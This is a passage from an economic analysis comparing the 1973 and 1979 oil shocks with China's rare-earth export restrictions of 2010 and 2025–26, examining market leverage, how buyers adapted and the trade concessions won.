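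Hamilton's best reply is that Arab and non-Arab countries should have behaved alike if they were merely adjusting to the market, but Iran pumped more oil while its Arab neighbours pumped less. Some of the governments pushing hardest for an embargo had no oil to sell. Hamilton accepts that the economic background was extremely important. Barsky and Kilian (2004), in *Oil and the Macroeconomy Since the 1970s*, accept that politics played some part, but argue that in late 1973 the producers didn't have to choose between political and economic aims.

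The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Iran's behaviour is hard to explain as a response to the market alone, but the cut is equally hard to blame for most of the price increase, because producers restored output after March 1974 and the price stayed high. The cut and fear of further cuts probably explain the timing and some of the January increase. The boom explains why a fairly small cut had such a large effect.

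Arab producers had also tried an embargo in 1967, but it failed because American oilfields had spare capacity and could supply Europe and Japan in an emergency. By March 1971 American producers were pumping as much as they could, and by the autumn of 1973 Saudi Arabia and Iran had almost no spare capacity left either. The Arab producers had gained leverage mainly because nobody else could pump much more at short notice, which market share doesn't measure.

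The link from oil to the recession is weaker still. Oil made up at most 4 percent of the cost of what the economy produced, so losing 7.5 percent of it should have directly reduced output by only about 0.3 percent. That calculation fails if an input runs out completely, as it did for some users of rare-earth magnets, but in 1973 most buyers could still get oil if they paid more. Any larger effect would have had to be indirect. Hamilton proposed that expensive fuel stops people from buying cars, which puts carworkers out of work. American car sales fell, but they had peaked almost a year before the war. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had also begun tightening monetary policy eight months before October. The oil shock probably made the recession worse without being its main cause.

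American price controls added to the shortage. The government had limited the price of domestic oil since 1971, which encouraged drivers to use more and gave companies little reason to look for new fields. More than a thousand filling stations had run out of petrol by June 1973, four months before the embargo. The economists Frech and Lee estimated that time spent in queues added 12 percent to the cost of petrol for city drivers in December 1973, and 50 percent in March 1974. Worried governments and companies were also building up stocks, which kept oil off the market when it was scarcest. Some of the harm people blame on the Arab producers therefore came from how buyers reacted to them.

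### How buyers adapted before 1979

On 7 November 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980 (U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*). But imports rose from 36 percent of the country's oil consumption in 1973 to nearly half in 1977, because old fields were producing less and price controls still kept fuel cheap. The share fell to a little over a quarter by 1985.

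Many of the alternatives that eventually helped were under way by 1975, and companies had found some of the most important oilfields before the embargo.

| Alternative | Discovery or decision | First results | Scale by 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaskan oil | Main field found in 1968; Congress approved the pipeline in November 1973 | 1977 | About 1.8 million barrels a day |
| British North Sea oil | First large fields found in 1970 and 1971 | 1975 | About 2.5 million barrels a day |
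| French nuclear power | Government plan of March 1974 | 1980 | About 65 percent of France's electricity |
| American fuel-economy standards | Law of December 1975 | 1978 models | 27.5 miles per gallon required of new cars, about double the 1974 average |
| American strategic oil reserve | Law of December 1975 | 1977 | Nearly 500 million barrels |

In 1985, Alaska and the British North Sea together produced almost as much oil as the Arab producers had withheld in November 1973. The American reserve held nearly as much oil as the world lost in that episode, by the lower estimate. Importing countries also founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to coordinate their emergency stocks.

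Very little of this was available in the first five years. OPEC still supplied two-thirds of the world's oil in 1977, according to Barsky and Kilian, a figure that probably leaves out the communist countries. The recession of 1974–75 brought down other commodity prices sharply, but oil stayed expensive. Barsky and Kilian therefore think that OPEC's market power mattered more in keeping prices up after 1974 than in raising them in 1973. OPEC earned a lot of money from this power but attached no political demands to it, unlike the Arab producers when they tried to use oil against Israel's supporters.

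### The 1979 shock and the collapse of 1986

The second oil shock began with strikes and revolution in Iran, not with an attempt to coerce buyers. Iran's output fell by 4.8 million barrels a day between October 1978 and January 1979, about 7 percent of world production. Saudi Arabia and others replaced about a third of that. By April 1979 the world was producing as much as it had the previous September, but most of the price increase was still to come. Oil rose from $19 a barrel in May to $25 in October and almost $34 by April 1980, and reached $39 in February 1981. Barsky and Kilian attribute at most a third of the increase to the boom that was raising commodity prices in general. Stockpiling by buyers who feared another shortage may explain part of the rest.

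This second increase led many buyers to stop using oil where they could. Oil produced about 17 percent of American electricity in both 1973 and 1977, but only about 4 percent by 1985, as coal and nuclear plants replaced oil-fired ones. World oil consumption fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983. The United States ended its controls on crude oil prices in January 1981, so American consumers and producers faced the world price.

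The 1979 shock caused only part of this. Utilities had ordered many of the nuclear and coal plants years earlier, and the fuel-economy law dated from 1975. A severe recession also reduced demand in the early 1980s, after central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. Roughly, the first shock started the slow projects. The second came as many of them were being finished, and it made people use less oil straight away. Without the second shock, prices in the early 1980s would have been lower, and OPEC would probably have kept its market for longer.

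High prices also attracted new competitors. Norway, Britain, Egypt, Angola, Malaysia and China all became significant suppliers, while Mexico and the Soviet Union expanded their output. By 1982 OPEC's share had fallen below half. OPEC tried to hold up the price by producing less, but members short of cash, such as Iran and Iraq, undercut the official price to sell more. Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts. Between 1981 and 1985 it shut down three-quarters of its production, or more than 7 million barrels a day, and the price still fell by a quarter.

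That was far more oil than all the Arab producers had withheld in November 1973, when the price was about to double. The comparison isn't exact, because the Saudi cut took four years and coincided with weak demand, but it shows how much leverage OPEC had lost. Saudi Arabia eventually gave up and began raising output again. The price fell from $27 a barrel in 1985 to a low of $12 in 1986.

### How long the catch-up took

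Buyers gained enough alternatives to OPEC's oil sometime between 1982, when its share fell below half, and early 1986, when the price collapsed. The catch-up time was therefore roughly nine to twelve years from October 1973. This estimate depends on counting lower consumption as a substitute for new supply, which seems right because a country that insulates its houses or buys smaller cars has less to lose from a cut-off, just as it would if it had found another supplier.

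In 1973 buyers already knew how to produce oil offshore, burn coal and build nuclear reactors, but developing new supplies and replacing old equipment took years. Oil from the main Alaskan field took nine years to reach the market after the field was discovered, because it needed a pipeline across the state, which opponents fought on environmental grounds. A typical car stays on the road for a decade or more and a power station runs for several decades, and few owners scrap either early just because fuel has become expensive. Companies also had to guess whether high prices would last. An oilfield that made money at $30 a barrel could lose money at $12, as many producers found when prices fell in 1986.

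OPEC regained some of its influence when demand recovered, and oil prices tripled between early 1999 and late 2000 as Norway and Mexico cooperated with its production cuts. But buyers kept much of the protection they had built up. In 2026, war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. At its peak, the disruption removed more than 12 million barrels a day from the market, which Malay Mail puts at 11.5 percent of world demand. That was a larger share than in 1973. *Crude Calculations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that six months into the war, inflation-adjusted oil prices were still well below the peaks of earlier crises. It attributes this to emergency stocks, oil from outside OPEC, and some luck, since the market had been heading for a surplus. China also helped by cutting its seaborne crude imports by more than 40 percent.

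The stocks could replace lost supply only for months. The world's inventories were nearing dangerously low levels when tankers began to move again in June, after more than 100 days, according to Bousso (2026) in *Is Hindsight 20/20?*.

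## Rare earths in 2010: why a 97 percent share achieved little

China gained very little from its dominance of rare earths in 2010, even though it produced 97 percent of the world's supply and one government set the rules. The Arab oil producers of 1973 supplied well under half of the world's oil and had to agree among themselves before they could cut it, so China should have done far better than they did if leverage depended only on market share. China's share gave it so little leverage partly because of how companies turn rare earths into magnets.

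### From ore to magnet

A mine crushes its ore and concentrates the minerals that contain rare earths. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and separates it into oxides of individual rare earths. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, mix the metal into alloys, grind the alloys to powder, and press and heat the powder into magnets. The strongest common type of magnet is mostly iron, with neodymium, praseodymium and a little boron. Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to magnets that must stay strong when hot, such as those in car motors.

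Separating the elements is the hard step, because they occur together in the same ore and are so alike chemically that no simple reaction isolates one. Plants repeatedly apply a solvent that takes up slightly more of one element than of its neighbour. If each pass multiplies the ratio between two elements by 1.5, going from an equal mixture to 99.9 percent purity takes about 17 passes, because 1.5 to the 17th power is roughly 1,000. A real plant also has to recover nearly all of the material and deal with more than a dozen elements, so separation can take hundreds of stages (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*).

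A mining company also can't choose which rare earths it digs up. Cerium and lanthanum make up about four-fifths of the rare earths in bastnaesite, the main ore at the Mountain Pass mine in California. Neodymium makes up about an eighth, and dysprosium only 0.03 percent. In 2025 a kilogram of lanthanum oxide sold for about $1 and a kilogram of neodymium oxide for $73. According to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, the four magnet elements account for 96 percent of the market by value but only half by weight. A mine that opens to supply magnet makers therefore also produces large amounts of material that it can barely sell.

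### How China reached 97 percent

In the 1980s the United States was the largest producer of rare earths, mainly because of the Mountain Pass mine. China overtook it with lower costs, weak environmental rules and state investment. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, said in 1992 that the Middle East had oil and China had rare earths. According to Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, the two countries' annual output was only 10,000 tonnes apart by 1994, and less than ten years later China was producing over 80,000 tonnes and the United States almost nothing. Mountain Pass stopped production in 2002. Other countries still had plenty of ore, but few companies wanted to mine it in competition with China, since the market was small and volatile and the work was dirty.

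### The trawler and the missing shipments

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group in the East China Sea that Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and China suspended high-level contacts. On 21 September Chinese companies stopped sending rare earths to Japan, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures. On 23 September a Chinese trade official denied that there was a ban, according to Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010). The next day Japanese prosecutors said they would release Zhan without charge.

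The shipments did not resume when Zhan went home. A month later Japan's trade minister, Akihiro Ohata, was still urging China to let them through, and industry officials said some cargoes for the United States and Europe had also stopped (domain-b's *China-Japan territorial stand off hits rare earths imports into Japan* (2010)). Two ships carrying rare earths left Chinese ports for Japan in November.

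Prices kept rising long after that. Cerium cost $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 and $150.55 at its peak, according to the website HumanProgress. The peak came in the summer of 2011, more than six months after shipments resumed, so the halt can't have been the main cause. Buyers also worried about China's export quotas, which applied to every country. In July 2010, two months before the collision, China's commerce ministry had cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent. That left the full-year quota almost 40 percent lower than in 2009.

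Even this cut took little metal off the market. Exporters had used only 53 percent of their quota in 2009 and were on course to use 93 percent in 2010, according to Dacha Capital estimates cited in Erickson (2019). Since the 2010 quota was about 60 percent of the 2009 quota, legal exports would have risen slightly, from 53 to about 56 percent of the 2009 quota. Much of the price spike probably came from buyers and speculators stockpiling for fear of a shortage, as oil buyers had done in the 1970s.

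### Was there an embargo?

Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 firms in October 2010, and 66 replied. All 31 that traded in rare earths said they were having difficulty importing them. In Vekasi's account of the survey, a quarter of them described new licensing procedures they could not complete, 35 percent said customs had denied export licences, and 45 percent said their goods were stuck in the customs area. China's premier, Wen Jiabao, said China had not obstructed the trade and would not do so, but a Chinese official acknowledged to Ohata that customs officers had stepped up their inspections. A government can stop trade in this way without issuing an order. Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China’s rare-earth policy* (2010) pointed out that the lack of any document also made it hard for Japan to complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

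Sceptics have relied mainly on the trade figures. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that the disruptions in Japan's imports did not fit a ban, and Linus Hagström noted that Japan had been complaining about China's rare earth policy well before September. The reductions in exports "were minimal", according to Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025).

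The survey and the trade figures can both be right. A complete halt lasting two months would hold back about a sixth of a year's supply, but most of that would not show in annual totals if exporters shipped more before or after the halt. Some Japanese traders had expected the quota to run out at the end of September anyway. Most likely, Chinese officials obstructed shipments to Japan for about two months, and Japan lost very little metal as a result.

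### Why the market share gave so little leverage

*Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, Eugene Gholz's 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives three reasons why China's near-monopoly did so little harm. One is that other companies were already building new supply. China had been tightening its quotas for years, and investors had noticed. By 2010 the American company Molycorp was preparing to reopen Mountain Pass, and the Australian company Lynas was developing the Mount Weld mine in Australia and a separation plant in Malaysia. In November 2010 the Japanese trading house Sojitz agreed with Lynas on exclusive import rights to more than 70 percent of a planned 22,000 tonnes a year, according to *China restarts rare earth shipments* (2010). Neither Molycorp nor Lynas could deliver much yet, but anyone who hoarded rare earths in 2011 knew that new supply was coming, which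 limited how long prices could stay high.

Gholz also points to weak enforcement. Smugglers took an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes of rare earths out of China each year, when the export quota was only about 30,000 tonnes. Other exporters stayed within the law by mixing rare earths into alloys that the quota did not cover. Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China’s self-correcting folly*, found it ironic that Chinese companies evaded their own government's quotas with tricks they had learned from evading other governments' trade restrictions. China had more than 2,000 rare-earth mines, over 300 of them illegal or dangerous, so officials had many producers to police.

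The third reason is that users found ways to use less. Many had chosen rare earths because they were cheap and convenient, and could manage with less once the price rose. Magnet makers such as Hitachi Metals developed alloys that needed smaller amounts, and oil refiners cut the amount in the catalysts that help turn crude into petrol. These savings came much faster than those that followed the oil shocks, because changing a catalyst's recipe takes less time than waiting for people to replace their cars. In 2011 exporters left more than a third of China's quota unused.

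The Japanese government encouraged this response in late 2010 by offering about ¥42 billion ($513 million) in subsidies, which aimed to cut the country's reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 127 aimed to reduce the use of rare earths, replace them or recycle them, and only seven aimed to find new sources. Japan's total demand for rare earths later fell 30 percent below its 2010 level, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy*.

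### Did China win anything?

Many people at the time thought Japan had given in. It released Zhan three days after the shipments reportedly stopped, and Japanese critics attacked Prime Minister Naoto Kan's government for yielding to pressure. The economist Paul Krugman called China "a rogue economic superpower". If the halt did free Zhan, China achieved this while losing almost no sales.

Gholz thinks Japan gave up little. Releasing one fisherman did not change who controlled the islands. The timing also makes it doubtful that the halt in rare earth shipments won his release. Three days is too short for a factory with any stocks to run out, and China was also pressuring Japan in other ways, including detaining four Japanese men it accused of filming a military site. If China had stopped the shipments to free Zhan, it would have had no reason to hold them up for another eight weeks after Japan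 released him.

If China hoped to weaken Japan's hold on the islands themselves, it failed. Japan's government bought several of them from their private owner in September 2012, which caused a bigger dispute than the collision had. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) noted that a month later China had not stopped rare-earth shipments again. Vekasi calls the use of rare earths as a bargaining chip a failure, partly because it pushed Japan to look for other suppliers and build closer ties with China's neighbours.

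### The bust

In October 2014, Gholz expected China's hold on the market to keep weakening as new suppliers grew. Most of the price increase had already disappeared. The United States had challenged China's export quotas at the WTO in March 2012. China defended the quotas as environmental protection, but the WTO rejected that argument in 2014, and China abolished them at the start of 2015. Beattie gives the market as much credit as the trade rules. By the time the United States won, the quotas had not restricted legal exports for several years.

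The same fall in prices ruined Molycorp. It had borrowed heavily to rebuild Mountain Pass while prices were high, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2015 with about $1.7 billion of debt. The mine shut again. A new company, MP Materials, later reopened it, and American mining recovered. But for years MP Materials sold its concentrate to China, so the United States still depended on China for separation, the difficult step.

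Lynas nearly failed too. It survived largely because Japan wanted a supplier outside China and was prepared to wait for one. Japan put $250 million into the company in 2011, according to CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026), and the Japanese lenders later lowered the interest on their loan and gave Lynas more time to repay it. When Japan's state resources agency finances a mine, it requires the owner to set aside part of the output for Japanese companies, so it had a reason to keep Lynas in business that an ordinary bank would not have had.

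The United States faced the same quotas and similar prices as Japan but did less to spread its purchases. Vekasi measures this with Hirschman's concentration index, reversed so that a higher score means a wider spread of suppliers. Both countries scored about 0.2 before 2010. By 2013–14 Japan had reached about 0.6, while the United States had fallen back to about 0.4. Using a statistical model, Vekasi concludes that the political shock of 2010, not just quotas and prices, drove Japan's effort. However, one of the two sharp jumps in Japan's score weakens this conclusion because it came in February 2009, well before the collision.

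### How dependent buyers still were in 2024

Before 2010 Japan bought more than 90 percent of its imported rare earths from China. By early 2018 the share had fallen to about 60 percent by weight. CSIS puts the 2024 share at 63 percent, counting only rare-earth metals, so Japan seems to have made little further progress after early 2018.

Even the 2024 figure probably understates how much Japan depended on China. Vietnam supplied another 32 percent of Japan's metal, but many of Vietnam's earlier exports to Japan came from Chinese mines. A joint venture of two Japanese companies owns one of the world's largest deposits, at Dong Pao in Vietnam, but has struggled to produce steadily there. CSIS calls claims that Japan has successfully reduced its reliance on China "misguided". In terms of the four stages of catching up, Japan had working alternatives on the market within a few years of 2010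 but still lacked sufficient volume in 2024.

Gholz's forecast was right about mining. China's share of rare earth mining fell from 97 percent in 2010 to about 69 percent in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures that Sanderson quotes. But China still did more than 90 percent of the refining and magnet-making in 2024. Sanderson finds that China's share of these later stages grew over the past decade while its share of mining fell.

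Part of the explanation is that the forces that weakened China's leverage in 2010 also hurt its competitors. Smuggling and savings brought prices down quickly, which helped buyers. But Molycorp and Lynas needed high prices for many years to pay for their mines and plants, and they had fewer customers because users had learned to manage with less. Once rare earths were cheap again, most buyers had no reason to pay extra for a supplier outside China. (Low prices can also be a deliberate defence against new competitors.)

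Mining was also the easiest stage to enter. A company with a good deposit can sell its concentrate to China's separation plants, as MP Materials did, whereas a new separation plant has to master hundreds of chemical stages and then find metal and magnet makers outside China to buy its output. Few such buyers were left. Chinese magnet makers had larger plants, nearby suppliers and a tax advantage. Prices in China include a 13 percent value-added tax, which the state refunds to companies that export magnets but not to those that export oxides or metals. A foreign magnet maker that bought its materials in China therefore paid more for them than its Chinese competitors.

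China meanwhile shut illegal mines and merged the legal ones into six state-backed groups, which addressed the weakness that smugglers had exploited. Since 2024 only two groups have been eligible for its mining and separation quotas. Companies outside China made the most progress with the more common elements, such as neodymium. Until 2025 they produced very little dysprosium or other heavy rare earths on a commercial scale. In April of that year China introduced export licences that mostly covered these heavier elements.

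## Rare earths in 2025 and 2026: why the same input won concessions

China's rare earth restrictions in 2010 won it little or nothing, but the ones it began in April 2025 won concessions. By that November, the United States had lifted or suspended three recent restrictions on technology sales to China, at least partly to restore its supply of rare earths.

### From licences to a truce

President Trump's tariffs and American chip controls triggered the new restrictions, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Over the following months, each government added restrictions and then withdrew some in exchange for relief from the other's.

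| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them | Blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China |
| May | Agrees to a truce but approves licences slowly | Agrees to the truce, then stops sales of chip-design software |
| June | Promises to review and approve export applications | Promises to cancel restrictive measures |
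| July | | Lifts the software ban and says it will license the H20 |
| September | | Extends its export blacklists to affiliates of listed companies |
| October | Adds five elements, processing equipment and some foreign-made goods | |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October rules for a year | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year and lowers tariffs |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension to the same date |

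Washington thought the slow approvals in May broke the spirit of the Geneva truce. It responded with the software ban, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025) reported that talks in London in June produced a framework under which China would approve export applications for controlled goods and the United States would cancel its own measures.

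The rules China announced on 9 October went much further. According to the IEA, the five added elements included holmium, which many magnet makers had been trying as a replacement for those restricted in April. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad if certain Chinese materials accounted for more than 0.1 percent of their value. A German factory selling a €200 motor to a German carmaker would have needed a Chinese licence if the motor contained more than 20 cents' worth of those materials. The United States has long used similar rules for semiconductors, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. China suspended the rule for foreign-made goods before it was due to start on 1 December 2025.

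China suspended the October rules, but the April licensing requirements for seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, have stayed in force. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) was therefore too optimistic in describing the November deal as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China promised general licences, which would cover many sales to American users at once. But by September 2026 Washington believed that China had not fully kept its promise of uninterrupted supply, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

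The two governments had still not agreed on anything beyond 10 January when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Kennedy of CSIS thought they might negotiate right up to the deadline (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Both leaders planned to attend the G20 summit in Florida in December.

China has treated gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and infrared optics, in much the same way. In 2024 it generally banned exports of both to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to the American military remains in force. Other countries could replace China's supply without opening new mines, because refiners can recover gallium while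 processing aluminium ore and germanium while processing zinc. But the markets are small, so few refiners will install the equipment unless a government guarantees them a price.

### How much harm the licences did

China's exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, the worst month. That was less than a tenth of the roughly 590 tonnes it exported in August, after shipments had recovered. Most reported factory stoppages were short. Ford's Chicago plant lost a week. Suzuki planned to restart its Swift line after 6 June, but the stoppage lasted about two and a half weeks.

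A long cut-off would have done far more damage. China exported 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, which the IEA says is enough to make components for millions of cars. Carmakers had little in stock and nowhere else to buy most of what they needed. The American government was therefore bargaining mainly to prevent future losses, which nobody can measure because the truces came before they happened.

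Some shortages lasted much longer. China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium, one of the seven elements, in the eight months after the April rule, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before it. Aerospace manufacturers need yttrium for coatings that stop engine parts from melting. In early 2026 they were rationing it and warning that they might have to pause some production. Exports had risen to 20 tons in February 2026, still less than a third of the amount in January 2025.

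Magnet exports to the United States were still unsteady in late 2026. They fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13 percent less than a year earlier, and prices remained high. The consultancy Capital Economics thought China was testing the limits of the truce by slowing its licence approvals.

### What China gained

The link to rare earths is clearest for chip-design software. Liu's *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks* reports that the United States stopped the sales in retaliation for China's hold on rare earths. It lifted the ban on 2 July 2025, after the London talks. But this was also the least valuable concession, because the ban would not have existed without the rare-earth dispute, and lifting it only put China back where it had been in April.

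Letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China was a more substantial concession. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits on what it could sell there. The Trump administration blocked the sales in April on national security grounds, then announced in July that they could resume. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. Lutnick's department issues the export licences, so his statement is unusually direct evidence that China's control of rare earths won a concession.

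Other officials gave different reasons. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Huawei and other Chinese firms already had an equivalent chip. In a letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quoted this claim and asked why the administration was removing controls it had called necessary three months earlier. Nvidia also had a strong reason to lobby for the change, since it expected the ban to cost it $15 billion in revenue, and its chief executive had met Trump a few days before the announcement. The government later arranged to take 15 percent of the proceeds. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) nevertheless saw the arrangement as a one-off that came out of the trade negotiations. Rare earths probably influenced the timing, but the administration might eventually have allowed the sales anyway.

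The H20's value to China depends on how many it could buy. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said a million H20s could significantly narrow the American lead in AI.

The third concession concerned American export blacklists. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. China's October rules followed within two weeks. Both governments suspended their new rules that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension to 10 January 2027, the same day China's ends. The matching dates make it fairly obvious that the two governments traded suspensions, although neither suspension mentions the other as a condition.

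The November deal also included a ten-point cut in American tariffs, but rare earths were not the only reason for it. Washington had imposed those tariffs over fentanyl, and China promised to stop shipments of the chemicals used to make it. China also agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

When Washington gave up the three technology restrictions, none had been in force for much more than three months. It kept the older controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking machines, which date from 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its chip rules by requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for data centres that want to offer Chinese clients large amounts of computing power. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction",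 but a week later it extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. The dispute over AI chips was still open after the summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

China may have gained more from restrictions that Washington never imposed. CSIS says that China's rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using tariffs, sanctions and export controls. This is plausible, since American officials now have to consider how China might retaliate, but it is hard to check because measures that officials quietly drop leave little public trace.

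### Why 2025 was different from 2010

China's share of rare-earth mining was lower in 2025 than in 2010, so its share of mining can't explain why it won more concessions in 2025. But it had much more control over its own industry by then. It had shut illegal mines and merged the legal ones, which made an export restriction much more likely to reduce what foreign buyers received.

China also had a better tool than in 2010, when its quotas applied to all countries and it denied stopping shipments to Japan. Its export licences are public and let officials decide sale by sale. When China eased its controls in November 2025, magnet exports to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, but those to the United States were 11 percent lower. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, while it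 held back supplies to the United States and, from January, to Japan. The ministry can also see from licence applications which foreign companies depend on which materials, and this could help it choose targets later.

The most important physical difference is that the 2025 rules covered heavy rare earths and the magnets made with them. China produces 99 percent of the heavy elements, according to Farrell Gregory, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Gregory thinks geology explains China's dominance better than its skill at refining, the reason people often give. The richest sources of heavy elements are clays in southern China and neighbouring Myanmar, where miners can wash the metals out with chemicals, a process that badly damages the local soil and water. Mountain Pass produces neodymium and praseodymium but no meaningful amount of dysprosium or terbium. An American magnet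 maker with enough neodymium would still have needed Chinese dysprosium to make magnets that work in hot motors.

Controlling magnets also closed a gap in the earlier system, which had let foreign manufacturers buy finished Chinese magnets freely. In 2025 a carmaker had to find a magnet maker outside China that also got its heavy elements from outside China.

Demand had grown as well. China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, more than three times as much as in the early 2000s. Electric cars and wind turbines now use large amounts of magnets, and their makers can't cut their use of rare earths as easily as oil refiners did by changing catalysts after 2010. Higher demand should weaken China's position in the long run, because a new mine or factory has more potential customers than Molycorp had, but it didn't help carmakers that needed magnets in May 2025.

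These changes gave China more leverage, but they don't fully explain the concessions. The trade war also gave both governments measures they could exchange. Washington could lift a five-week-old software ban without giving up any longstanding policy, and present the result as a deal. During the trade war of 2019–20, China threatened to restrict rare earths but never did. It was already the dominant supplier then, so it must have since become more willing to use its position, more confident that doing so would work, or both.

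China tightened its controls on rare-earth sales to Japanese firms in 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's comments on Taiwan. CSIS thinks the controls are meant to discourage Japan from supporting Taiwan in a war. Magnet exports to Japan fell by 52 percent in July and 17 percent in August from a year earlier, and exports of rare-earth compounds fell by 48 percent in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). China was still restricting supplies eight months after it began, which suggests that Japan had not given it what it wanted. Japan can't easily give up its position on Taiwan, just as Europe couldn't deliver the Israeli withdrawal that Arab oil producers demanded in 1973. China seems to win concessions mainly when it asks for something the target can realistically give.

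### What the licences cost China

Critics of the controls argue that they are imprecise and hurt Chinese companies. Evidence from the first months supports this view. China's dispute was with Washington, but its licensing requirement stopped production at Suzuki and several European plants, and Chinese magnet makers lost sales worldwide. Officials who must check every sale will delay orders for windscreen-wiper motors as well as orders for missile parts.

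China has since reduced this cost by choosing whom to supply. The United States bought about 590 tonnes of magnets in August 2025, roughly an eighth of China's average monthly exports in 2024. A complete ban on sales to American buyers would therefore leave Chinese magnet makers with most of their foreign customers. The record exports of early 2026 suggest that the industry as a whole has not suffered much so far. The targeting is still imperfect, since exports to Germany fell by 22 percent in August 2026 although Germany was not a party to either dispute.

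The controls may hurt China more later, if its customers find other suppliers. CSIS says they have already "backfired" by persuading governments to cooperate on new supply chains. Governments have promised a lot of money, but CSIS says in the same paper that China keeps significant leverage, so it is too early to call the controls a failure. Gregory expects China to use the controls again soon, since its leverage will shrink as other countries build their own supply.

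### Paying for another source

CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare-earth projects in about a year. Much of that money is still promised only in letters of intent, which lenders can withdraw.

The largest early investment went to MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares and became its biggest shareholder. The department also lent the company $150 million, partly for equipment to separate heavy elements, and signed a ten-year purchase agreement covering all the magnets from a planned second factory.

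The most unusual part of the deal guarantees MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, with the government paying the difference if the market price is lower. At neodymium oxide's 2025 price of about $73, the government would pay about $37 a kilogram, or $37 million for every thousand tonnes. This protects the company against the kind of fall in prices that bankrupted Molycorp, its predecessor at Mountain Pass, and makes it harder for Chinese producers to drive it out of business by selling cheaply. The company soon raised another $1 billion from private lenders. The government has offered the Australian company Lynas the same minimum price.

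The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades, but that covered only a third of what it used. China supplied 71 percent of the imports, and so nearly half of American consumption. These figures exclude the rare earths inside imported magnets, motors and other products.

Production of heavy rare earths outside China is at a much earlier stage. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial amounts of dysprosium oxide, at its plant in Malaysia. Even small amounts could help, because with the values Clayton and colleagues use for ordinary goods, reducing a supplier's share from 99 to 90 percent lowers the price multiplier from 2.5 to 1.6. But Lynas would have far too little dysprosium to protect buyers that much if China cut off everyone at once.

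New refineries also need ore that contains heavy elements. The United States has promised $565 million to a mine in Brazil with such ore, and it is backing a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Brazil has some of the world's largest reserves but mined only 20 tons of rare-earth oxide in 2024.

### Stocks, substitutes and Chinese equipment

Stockpiles could protect buyers sooner than new mines. Congress has provided an extra $2 billion for the National Defense Stockpile, which covers many materials, and a programme called Project Vault aims to build a second stockpile for the wider economy. Rare earths should be cheap to store compared with oil. At an assumed $100 a kilogram, a year of US magnet imports at the August 2025 rate would cost about $700 million. But magnets are hard to stockpile because different products need different shapes and grades. A government can store oxides or metals more easily,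 but then it needs factories outside China that can turn them into magnets.

Buyers can also use less of the scarce elements. Better cooling lets a motor work with magnets that contain little or no dysprosium. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are much weaker, so motors that use them have to be larger. Some electric cars use motors with electromagnets instead of permanent magnets. Each option usually requires redesigning and retesting the product, which takes longer than changing suppliers. Substitution is also risky if the replacement comes from China, as magnet makers learned when China added holmium to its export control list.

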